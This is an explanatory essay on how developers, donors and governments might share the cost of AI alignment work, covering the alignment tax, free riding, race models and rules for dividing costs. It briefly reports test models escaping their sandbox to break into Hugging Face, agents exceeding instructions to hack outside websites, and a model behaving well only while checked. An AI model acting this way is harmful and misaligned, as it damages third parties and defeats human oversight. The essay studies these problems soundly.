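# How AI developers, researchers and governments can share the cost of alignment work

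## What alignment costs and who pays for it now

Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. It is needed because of how companies build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. It can then continue a document, but it has not been trained to be useful, so the developer trains it again. People write sample answers, and other people compare the model's answers and mark the better ones. A second model learns to predict these judgments, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Alignment work also includes testing models for unwanted behaviour, monitoring them in use, and looking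 for methods that will still work when models do tasks too hard for people to check.

Alignment work takes money, computing power, skilled staff and time. Much of this comes from frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. But the work can also prevent serious harm to people who never use those models, and it can produce methods that help companies that did nothing to develop them. Because so many others benefit, it makes sense to look at ways to share the cost.

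### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost of an aligned AI system over an otherwise equal unaligned one. Much of this cost is lost performance and time rather than money. The idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term, according to the essay *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*. *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, describes two extremes and says the truth is probably somewhere between them. If the tax is zero, the aligned system is as good as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If the tax is total, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none.

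Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the alignment tax into lost performance, development cost and delay before deployment. Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote it shortly after ChatGPT's release.

Lost performance means that the aligned model does worse than its unaligned baseline at some task. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions, scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. The engineers recovered most of the loss by mixing pre-training text back into the later training. Leike suggests pricing such losses in computing: how much more computation does the aligned model need, each time it answers, to match the baseline? A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one pays a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax by the same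 definition is 30%, because three of the four are extra. (Leike's own figure is 40%, which counts all four.)

The performance tax can also be negative. Human judges preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. That comparison leaves out content restrictions, which can drive customers away. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people adopted those two. Leike calls this a correlation because the products also differed in other ways.

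Development cost is the expense of the alignment work itself: researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who give feedback. For InstructGPT, Leike's rough guess was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that effort did not depend on the size of the model, so it would be a smaller share of the cost of a more expensive model, although in practice a bigger budget tends to justify a bigger alignment team. More recently, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. That is about 2% of the company's staff, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on its stock-market filing, put at about 5,300 at the end of September. Dozens of technical staff had moved earlier, mostly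 from the teams that train and run the models, and part of the cost is what they would have built there.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said it was delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard; no security incident had forced the decision. He also called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. Bloomberg put Anthropic's unaudited revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8bn, or about $1.3bn a week. That figure does not measure the cost of the delay, because the company kept selling its existing models and only postponed revenue from the next one.

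Aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, the company could do the equivalent work in three months because it could reuse data and code. He doubted that these savings would carry over to much more capable models, which would need different techniques.

An alignment method can be competitive in one way and uncompetitive in another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* gives the example of value learning, the attempt to train advanced AI systems to have human values. It suggests, based on an impression rather than a measurement, that value learning would sacrifice little performance and be fairly cheap, but would take longer to get working than other approaches. Such a delay matters for cost-sharing because a fund that covers a developer's alignment spending cannot give back the time the developer has lost to a competitor.

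### Research cost and implementation cost

Christiano describes two ways to deal with the alignment tax. One is to get developers and governments to pay it, so that they hold a system back until it is aligned. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by finding cheaper ways to align those already in use.

Making the tax smaller requires research, which has its own cost. The research cost is the one-time cost of finding an alignment method that every developer could then use. The implementation cost is the cost of applying alignment methods to a particular model, which each developer bears for itself. Working out how to train a model from human comparisons was a research cost, while hiring people to compare the answers of next year's model and paying for the computing to train it on those comparisons are implementation costs. Anthropic has also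 introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help with research on its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Like other implementation costs, the wait recurs with every model, and no other company can take it on for Anthropic.

A published alignment method is what economists call a public good, because one developer can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude those who did not pay. A free rider benefits from a public good without paying its share of the cost. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. During tests in 2026, AI models broke into the systems of companies that had no say in how the tests were run, and the damage to those companies was an externality of the developers' decisions.

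Research costs and implementation costs need different sharing mechanisms. Developers can pool research costs. If ten of them need the same method, they can split the cost of developing it once, and outsiders such as donors and governments can contribute. Pooled funds, joint research programmes and levies that pay for research all work this way. Pooling does much less for implementation costs, because ten models still need ten rounds of training and testing, and a payment towards one model mainly helps the company that sells it. Governments and industry bodies can instead use common standards, legal duties and liability to make every competitor bear a similar implementation cost. These measures don't reduce the cost, but they remove most of the advantage of avoiding it.

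In practice, the two costs overlap somewhat. The data and code that cut OpenAI's delay from nine months to three came from work on particular models, but they could have saved other developers time too if OpenAI had given them away. Spending on shared tools can therefore lower everyone's implementation cost later.

Nobody yet knows whether alignment research will be a recurring cost or a one-time one. Leike considers both possibilities, assuming that AI systems do much of the research. In the first, each new generation of models needs further alignment work. Suppose this work would cost 1% of the new model's development budget if the AI systems doing it carried no alignment tax. Even a tax of 1,000% would raise the cost only to 11%, which a developer could afford as long as the performance losses did not compound from one generation to the next. In the second, researchers find a solution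 that works for models of any capability, and humanity must raise enough money to cover its cost before it is too late. One large round of funding could pay for such a solution, whereas repeated work would need permanent funding.

### Who pays now

Developers, philanthropic donors and governments all pay for alignment work. Only the donors' part has a usable estimate.

Developers may well spend the most on alignment, but there is no reliable figure for what their safety teams cost, individually or combined. Anthropic, for example, spent $8.95bn on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, estimates that at least $5.93bn of this went on training, research and internal use. That breakdown doesn't list safety separately, and Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool without disclosing how it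 decides the split. The number of safety staff wouldn't give a reliable figure either, because their use of computing depends on their experiments. The $5.93bn averages about $1.1m per Anthropic employee over the six months, but a hundred safety researchers might have used more than $100m of computing in that time or very little.

Alignment spending is also hard to define. Training from human feedback makes a model both safer and more appealing to customers, so a company could book the expense as either safety or product development. The staff Anthropic moved in November work on security as well as alignment. The company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which is valuable but is not alignment work in the sense used here.

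A company that gives its safety team more resources must take them from someone else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer with a committed stock of computing. Extra computing for safety must come from either customers or capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. Taking it from customers reduces their service but leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research delays those dates, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait for better models. Which option sacrifices less depends on how much customers gain after the period of rapid advance ends. If that gain is above a certain threshold, the developer should take computing only from customers; otherwise, it should cut capability research as well. These results come from a simulation and don't describe what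 any company does now. But the constraint is real, since Anthropic reports that customer demand exceeds the computing it has.

The best source on donor spending is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of the main funders from mid-2026. Its entries add up to about $550m for 2025 and about $1.8bn expected for 2026. Many are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The $350m expected from Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, is a half-year figure doubled. The totals also cover AI safety in a wide sense. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's $250m entry for 2026 is for a programme that includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Spending on alignment alone must be lower, but the difference can't be calculated from the list.

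A few donors dominate the funding. Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, accounts for $400m of the 2025 sum. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the large funders have been in the field for years, and the bulletin's compiler was struck by how little money had come from people newly worried about AI. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, so its grants count as philanthropy even though the money comes from the value of a frontier developer. Far larger sums may follow. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) starts from an estimate of roughly $370bn in philanthropic assets and tries to model how much of it donors might give to AI safety.

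Governments fund alignment work through university grants and public AI safety institutes. No reliable total exists for what they spent on it in 2025 or 2026. Adding up the institutes' budgets would overstate the spending, since the institutes also test models for misuse and advise on policy.

Safe Superintelligence shows most clearly how much the total depends on the definition of safety funding. The company, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, has raised a reported $8bn, according to *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026). The company describes a safe superintelligence as its only product. Counting all its capital as safety funding gives a sum more than three times the donors' figures for 2025 and 2026 combined, while treating it as one more company building powerful AI adds nothing to the total.

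The donors' figures look small compared with those in the developers' accounts. Anthropic's revenue figure below comes from its filing with the American securities regulator, as summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. OpenAI's figures come less directly, from *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which repeats them from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified.

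| | Period | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors' giving to AI safety | 2025 | about $0.55bn | sum of best guesses |
| Donors' giving to AI safety | 2026 | about $1.8bn | expected |
| Anthropic's revenue | 2025 | $4.6bn | company filing |
| Anthropic's revenue | first half of 2026 | $16.3bn | company filing; half-year figures are normally unaudited |
| Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use | first half of 2026 | at least $5.9bn | estimate by Tom's Hardware |
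| OpenAI's revenue | 2025 | $13.1bn | audited, but leaked and not filed |
| OpenAI's costs | 2025 | $34bn | audited, but leaked and not filed |

In 2025, donors gave an amount equal to about 3% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earned. Their expected giving for all of 2026 is less than a third of what Anthropic alone spent in six months on computing for training, research and internal use. These comparisons don't show what share of revenue the industry spends on safety, because they leave out developers' spending on their own safety teams, which could raise the proportions considerably.

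Anthropic has plenty of cash, but computing power and time are harder for it to come by. It had $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised another $81bn when it went public on 19 November. When it gives weeks or chips to alignment, a competitor may be using its own for something else.

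## Why each developer spends too little

A developer that pays for shared alignment research bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others. If its own share of the benefit is worth less than the cost, the developer is better off waiting for someone else to pay. When every developer reasons this way, the research doesn't happen, even though all of them would have gained from it.

### The free-rider problem in numbers

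Four hypothetical developers, A, B, C and D, earn $60bn, $30bn, $9bn and $1bn a year. They are considering a research programme that would cost $1bn and produce methods all four could use. It would be worth $1.6bn to them in total, split in proportion to revenue: $960m for A, $480m for B, $144m for C and $16m for D. We assume for now that every dollar of research is as useful as the last.

Each dollar then returns 96 cents to A, 48 to B, 14.4 to C and 1.6 to D. Together they get back $1.60, a profit of 60 cents. But a developer that pays the whole dollar alone gets back only its own part, so A loses 4 cents on every dollar it pays, B loses 52 cents, C 85.6 and D 98.4.

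An agreement to share the cost doesn't remove the temptation to underpay. Suppose the four developers agree to pay in proportion to revenue, which is one possible rule. The table compares each developer's net gain if everyone pays with its net gain if it alone breaks the agreement and the programme shrinks by the amount it withholds.

| | Agreed payment | Net gain if all four pay | Net gain if only this developer withholds | Net gain if nobody pays |
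|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $600m | $360m | $384m | 0 |
| B | $300m | $180m | $336m | 0 |
| C | $90m | $54m | $131m | 0 |
| D | $10m | $6m | $15.8m | 0 |

Every developer would rather have all four pay than have nobody pay, but each also gains by dropping out while the others continue. If A drops out, B is paying $300m for research that is now worth only $192m to it, so B has a reason to leave too. Economists call this a public-goods game.

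Alignment research also benefits people other than the developers, for example by preventing accidents that would have hurt the public. If we assume this benefit is $3 for each dollar spent (nobody has measured the real figure), the social return is $4.60 on the dollar. A counts 96 cents of this, or about 21%, and D counts about a third of 1%. Even if the four developers acted as one company, they would count only $1.60, or 35%.

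That gap limits what developers can achieve by cooperating with one another. If another project were half as valuable to everybody, each dollar spent on it would return 80 cents to the four developers together and $1.50 to everyone else. Society would get back $2.30 per dollar, but the developers would lose 20 cents, so no agreement among them would make the project worth funding. A government, a donor or someone else would have to pay on behalf of the other beneficiaries.

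### When one developer is large enough

A loses only 4 cents on each dollar it spends. If its share of the developers' benefit rose from 60% to 65%, each dollar would return $1.04, and A would be $40m better off paying for the whole $1bn programme than going without it. B, C and D would receive research worth $560m to them and pay nothing. A could ask them to contribute, but they would know that A had a reason to go ahead even if they refused.

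The economist Mancur Olson made this point in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A group with one very large member may get its public good because that member pays for it, while the small members benefit without paying. In the example, a developer gains from spending $1 once its share of the benefit exceeds 62.5%, because 62.5% of $1.60 is $1. A would also pass that threshold if it bought C, since the merged company would have 69% of the benefit.

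The switch from paying nothing to paying for everything is sudden only because every dollar in the example is equally useful. In practice, researchers would probably start with the most promising projects. Suppose the first dollar is worth $3.20 to the four developers together, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $1bn. The full programme is still worth $1.6bn to them. With its original 60% share, A now gains by paying for the first $479m. The other three pay nothing, because even the first dollar would return only 96 cents to B, which has the largest share of the three. But the four together would do best by spending about $688m, and if the benefit to everyone else falls in the same way, society would do best with about $891m. So a developer can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on research that its rivals also use and still spend too little.

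### Total effort, best effort and the weakest participant

In these examples, the benefit depends on how much everyone spends in total. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared this case with two others. Only the largest single contribution counts for a best-shot good, and only the smallest counts for a weakest-link good, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. He showed that groups tend to fall further short of the right amount with best-shot goods than in the ordinary case, and less far short with weakest-link goods.

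Experiments support this ordering. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had participants contribute one after another under all three rules, and the results strongly confirmed the theory's predictions. They also noted that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts. It is unclear how far this carries over to companies with shareholders and billions of dollars at stake.

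In much alignment research, progress depends on total effort, because each new test, dataset or repeated experiment adds to what the field knows. The search for one method that would work on models of any capability is closer to a best-shot good, because once one group has found and published it, the other groups' attempts add little. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for the one with the most money and the best researchers to find it. Having several groups try can still be worthwhile, since nobody knows beforehand which attempt will succeed.

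Safe deployment often depends on the least careful developer. If three developers block requests for help with a cyberattack and the fourth does not, the attacker can use the fourth developer's model. A developer that fails to block such requests also loses the safety it would have shared with the others, so free riding tends to be milder in these cases. But this deters only developers with enough at stake.

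Suppose a stricter test before release would cost each of the four developers $20m. If all four apply it, they avoid losses worth $1.6bn, divided between them as before. If even one refuses, the test prevents nothing. A would gain a net $940m, B $460m and C $124m, but D would pay $20m to avoid a loss of $16m, so it refuses. The smallest company in the market can therefore block a measure that would return twenty times its total cost. The other three would gain by paying D a little over $4m to take part, or a government could require the test.

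### A race in which safety costs speed

Free riding explains why developers hold back from research that their rivals could use. Competition can also make them cut corners on the safety of their own models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this second problem.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Differences in capability usually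 decide the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Take the case where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

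s = μ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With four teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With two teams and the same μ and e, the risk is zero. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, and a team that will probably lose has less to fear from making its own AI unsafe.

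Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Four teams, e = 1 | Four teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 60% | 36% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 61% | 39% |

A team that knows only its own capability gambles when it is weak, because it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80% risk of disaster, because any more caution would give the runner-up a reason to cut its own safety and try to overtake. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, can't tell whether a gamble would help them.

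There are exceptions. When μ and e are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. With four teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 80% if teams know everyone's capability and 84% if they know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and μ is high, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to four cuts the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%.

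These percentages illustrate the model and are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e for real companies. The model also has a single finish line and lets each team choose only once. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI development may be a race without an end, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. Being first also may not bring a large advantage, since a later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that matters more than arriving early, companies have less reason to cut corners.

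A newer paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that react to each other. Each can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. When the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. If this risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and each firm's concern for its own future profits can be enough to make it slow down. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and would slow down more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

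Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The conclusions differ because a team in the 2013 model that learns of a close rival can only respond by taking more risk, whereas firms in the newer model can watch each other and respond when one breaks its restraint. The newer assumption seems closer to today's industry, where companies release one AI model after another and adjust to what their competitors do.

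In their model, faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms possibly could. Paying for more shared alignment research may therefore help slow a race but not be enough to stop it.

The number of companies seems to matter in newer models too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that when an industry with a fixed pool of resources splits into more firms, more of those resources go into speed.

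### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked when companies would choose to develop AI responsibly in the expectation that others would do the same. They call this cooperating, and it doesn't require companies to stop competing on anything else. A company's choice depends on four payoffs: a if both sides cooperate, b if it cooperates and the other side doesn't, c if it takes advantage of the other side's cooperation, and d if neither cooperates. If it thinks the other side will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

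p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Each part of this formula gives one factor that favours cooperation:

- High trust: the company thinks the others are likely to cooperate (a high p).
- Shared upside: everyone gains a lot if all cooperate (a high a).
- Low exposure: a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't (b is not too bad).
- Low advantage: a company gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation (a low c).
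- Shared downside: everyone suffers if nobody cooperates (a low d).

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives everyday examples. A manufacturer of USB connectors has little to gain from ignoring the standard (low advantage), because its product would not fit most devices. When the European Union required lead-free solder in electronics, a manufacturer that complied had little to fear from one that didn't (low exposure), because the other could not sell its products there.

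Trust is not always enough to make a developer pay, as the example of the four developers shows. Treat B, C and D as one player and ask whether A should pay its $600m. A gains $360m if everyone pays (a), loses $24m if it pays alone (b), gains $384m if only the others pay (c) and gets nothing if nobody pays (d). Paying leaves A $24m worse off whatever the others do, so even complete trust doesn't help. A will have a reason to pay only if the payoffs change, for example through a $30m fine for not paying or a pledge that binds only if everyone signs it. Trust does matter in the example of the stricter release test. C should pay for the test if it sees more than about a 14% chance that all the others will apply it too, while A needs only about a 2% chance and D should refuse however likely it is.

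The events of 2026 give a mixed picture of these factors, of which shared downside is the easiest to illustrate. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broken into part of the systems behind Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face bore the damage, but OpenAI's competitors could also suffer if the public and regulators come to distrust the whole industry.

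On 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency for consumer protection and competition, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its failure, so the disclosure cannot have brought the investigation on OpenAI's rivals. According to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), several companies, not just OpenAI, had disclosed that their AI agents had exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites.

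In October, the FTC subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026), which shows that one regulator can scrutinize competitors together. It is impossible to say how much of Anthropic's legal burden comes from OpenAI's conduct, and it is unclear whether either company will pay a penalty. When the inquiry became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation of the law (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

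Shared losses do less to restrain small companies. If an accident at D cost the four developers $1bn in lost sales, spread in proportion to revenue, D would lose only $10m. Costs that fall only on the careless company restrain it more. In September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against the company, alleging inadequate safety measures. If such cases succeed, developers will gain less by spending too little.

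Trust is harder to judge. After Anthropic's Amodei called for slower development in September, the heads of several competitors, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, voiced support. But public statements are easy to make, and rivals have difficulty checking what happens inside one another's labs. Walker also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of possible security incidents, some previously unknown to the public. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said the companies were trying to frighten Americans into supporting regulation that would keep smaller competitors from catching up.

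Exposure and advantage probably remain the greatest obstacles, because a company that waits still risks losing ground to one that doesn't. Yet Anthropic postponed the training of its next model, and OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly in safety tests. Fear of an expensive accident could explain such decisions even if the companies sought only profit, but that explanation may be incomplete. Askell and her co-authors assume that companies are driven only by profit because this is a kind of worst case. They don't find the assumption plausible, since the people who run and staff these companies care about what their products do.

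### Doesn't alignment pay for itself?

The most serious objection to this argument is that developers already have a reason to pay for alignment work, because alignment makes products sell. A business won't let an AI agent handle its accounts if the agent ignores instructions or leaks customers' data. InstructGPT's success with human judges also supports the objection.

The objection is right about a good deal of alignment work, and in the four-developer example a small extra return would change A's decision. Suppose A could use the results of the shared programme a few months before its rivals, and this head start was worth another 10 cents on each dollar. A would get back $1.06 and pay for the programme by itself. An extra 10 cents would not change B's decision, because B starts 52 cents short, and it would hardly matter to D. A would also favour the projects that gave it a head start,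 which are not necessarily the ones that prevent the most harm.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The firms could be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. These mistakes cost the agencies money, and the agencies can reduce them by paying for more safety training. Competition in this market generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. This is because an agency with fewer costly mistakes can take business from its rivals, which benefits that agency but not the industry as a whole.

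The provider has a weaker incentive. Its safety training helps every agency, but the provider has to bargain with each of them over fees and recovers only part of the value it creates. It may therefore spend too little even on the kind of safety that customers want. Frontier developers are often in the provider's position, but they also face the agencies' incentives when they sell chatbots directly to the public. Tsoy's results are theoretical and cover everyday errors that more training data can reduce. He explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

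The market will probably pay for much of the work that makes a model follow instructions, avoid offensive answers and refuse to give advice it isn't qualified to give, because customers notice these failures and can switch to another developer. The commercial incentive is weaker for several other kinds of work.

Buyers have no good way of judging how likely a complex model is to fail, so they can't reward developers for making safer ones. Askell and her co-authors warn that developers and regulators may not know how likely failure is either. Buyers could learn more by waiting for accidents, but that is a poor method if the accidents are irreversible. A model that behaves well whenever someone is checking would satisfy its customers until it caused serious harm.

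Harm to people who aren't customers counts for even less. When agents from OpenAI and other developers broke into companies' systems, those companies could not punish the developers by cancelling a subscription. Very large harms also exceed what a company can pay. A developer worth $50bn can lose at most $50bn, whether an accident causes $50bn of damage or $5tn, so it has little financial reason to care about the difference.

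The market also gives developers little reason to pay for early research on models that don't exist yet. Such research is expensive at the start, may produce nothing useful, and helps competitors if it succeeds. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that these upfront costs and spillovers probably lead to too little exploratory safety research, and that public grants remain essential to fund it. Exploratory research is also the kind most likely to be a best-shot good, for which free riding tends to be worst.

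The gap may not be inevitable. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't usually compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and her co-authors think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures are weaker in AI.

### What governments know about the shortfall

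The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, treats these incentives as a market failure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Many of the harms fall on third parties. If someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the harm to the victim doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. The review also finds that companies investing heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first, and that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share.

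The review doesn't estimate how much more companies ought to spend. That would require knowing what they spend now, for which no figure exists, and how much harm further work would prevent, which is even harder to determine. The case that developers spend too little rests mainly on economic theory, experiments with other public goods and a small number of incidents. It is a strong case, but it gives almost no indication of how large the shortfall is.

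There is also little evidence on whether companies can correct the problem by themselves. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence of how well these work in the long term. Too few companies report incidents or monitor results in a way that lets outsiders judge. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may allow harm that earlier action could have prevented.

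## Rules for dividing the bill

Developers that agree to fund shared research must still decide how much each owes. They could all pay the same amount, or each could pay according to its means, the risk it creates, the benefit it receives, or the extra cost its own needs add. Each rule sounds reasonable, but they produce very different bills for the same $1bn programme.

If no authority can make developers pay, the division also has to leave each of them better off. The programme is worth $960m to A, $480m to B, $144m to C and $16m to D, and a developer billed more than its figure will stay out. A developer billed less may still not pay, since it would gain more if the others paid for the programme.

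### Equal shares and ability to pay

The simplest rule treats the developers as equals:

payment = total cost / number of developers

Under equal shares, each of the four companies pays $250m. All of them get the same access to the results, so they can reasonably expect the same bill and the same vote on how to spend the money, and none has to disclose its accounts. But C would lose $106m and D would lose $234m, so both would stay out. A and B would then owe $500m each. That is $20m more than the research is worth to B, so B would leave too, and A won't pay $1bn alone for research worth $960m to it. Equal shares can work among companies of similar size, but here they would end the programme. They also give companies a reason to merge. If A bought C, the three remaining companies would owe $333m each, and the merged company would pay $167m less than A and C would have paid separately.

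Ability to pay starts from the idea that a given sum is a smaller sacrifice for a rich company than for a poor one. With revenue as the measure, the formula is:

payment = total cost × own revenue / revenue of all developers

Each company pays 1% of its revenue, so A pays $600m, B $300m, C $90m and D $10m. All four gain more than they pay, and a merger doesn't change the total that the merged companies owe.

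Revenue can be a poor guide to what a company can afford, though. According to leaked figures, OpenAI spent over $20bn more than it earned in 2025. A charge on profit would have collected nothing from it, even though its investors were willing to cover the loss. Charging by any measure of wealth is also open to a moral objection, because two developers with the same income pay the same even if one takes far more care than the other.

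### Payment by those who create the risk

Environmental law has a principle that the polluter pays. Applied to AI, it means that a company that endangers other people should bear the cost of making its technology safe:

payment = total cost × expected harm from own models / expected harm from all models

Expected harm is the probability of each kind of accident or misuse multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose assessors trace 40% of the expected harm to A, 20% to B, 10% to C and 30% to D, a small but careless company. D would then owe $300m, nearly a third of its yearly revenue. A supporter of the principle would call this right, because D can reduce its bill by taking more care, and shouldn't be in the market if it can't afford to be careful.

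Nobody can calculate these percentages with any confidence. Domino and Weedon argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026) that what people present as objective risk comes from human choices about what to name, measure and address. Assessors who counted only cyberattacks and weapons would charge very little to a company whose image generator produces intimate pictures of people without their consent. Harms are also hard to trace to their source, a difficulty that the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a British parliamentary report, includes among the problems with existing protections.

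Causes can also overlap. Suppose a developer leaves out a safeguard, a bank ignores the instructions for using the model, and together these mistakes cause an accident that costs $100m. Either company could have prevented all of the damage. If each has to pay for the harm it could have prevented, they pay $200m in total.

### Payment by those who benefit

Under the benefit principle, nobody pays for other people's gains:

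payment = total cost × own benefit / benefit to all developers

The shares in the example are again $600m, $300m, $90m and $10m, but only because the example assumes that benefits follow revenue.

The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl developed this idea in 1919, and economists call the result Lindahl pricing. Each party pays a price per unit of a public good equal to what the last unit is worth to it. In the earlier version of the example where each further dollar of research is worth less than the last, the four developers do best by spending about $688m. At that point one more dollar brings them $1 in benefits, of which A gets 60 cents, B 30, C 9 and D 1. If they split the cost of every dollar in those proportions, they all want a programme of that size, because a smaller one would leave out research worth more to each developer than its share of the cost, and a larger one would include research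 worth less. Lindahl prices therefore settle how much to spend as well as who pays, and the bills come to about $413m for A, $206m for B, $62m for C and $7m for D.

Dividing the bill in proportion to benefit requires knowing what the research is worth to each developer, and developers have a reason to understate it. In the $1bn programme, if B declares a benefit of $240m instead of $480m, the declared benefits still add up to $1.36bn. The programme goes ahead, but B's bill falls from $300m to about $176m and the others pay the difference. If A also declares half its true benefit, the total falls to $880m. The programme then appears to cost more than it is worth, so the developers cancel it, although it would have left all four better off.

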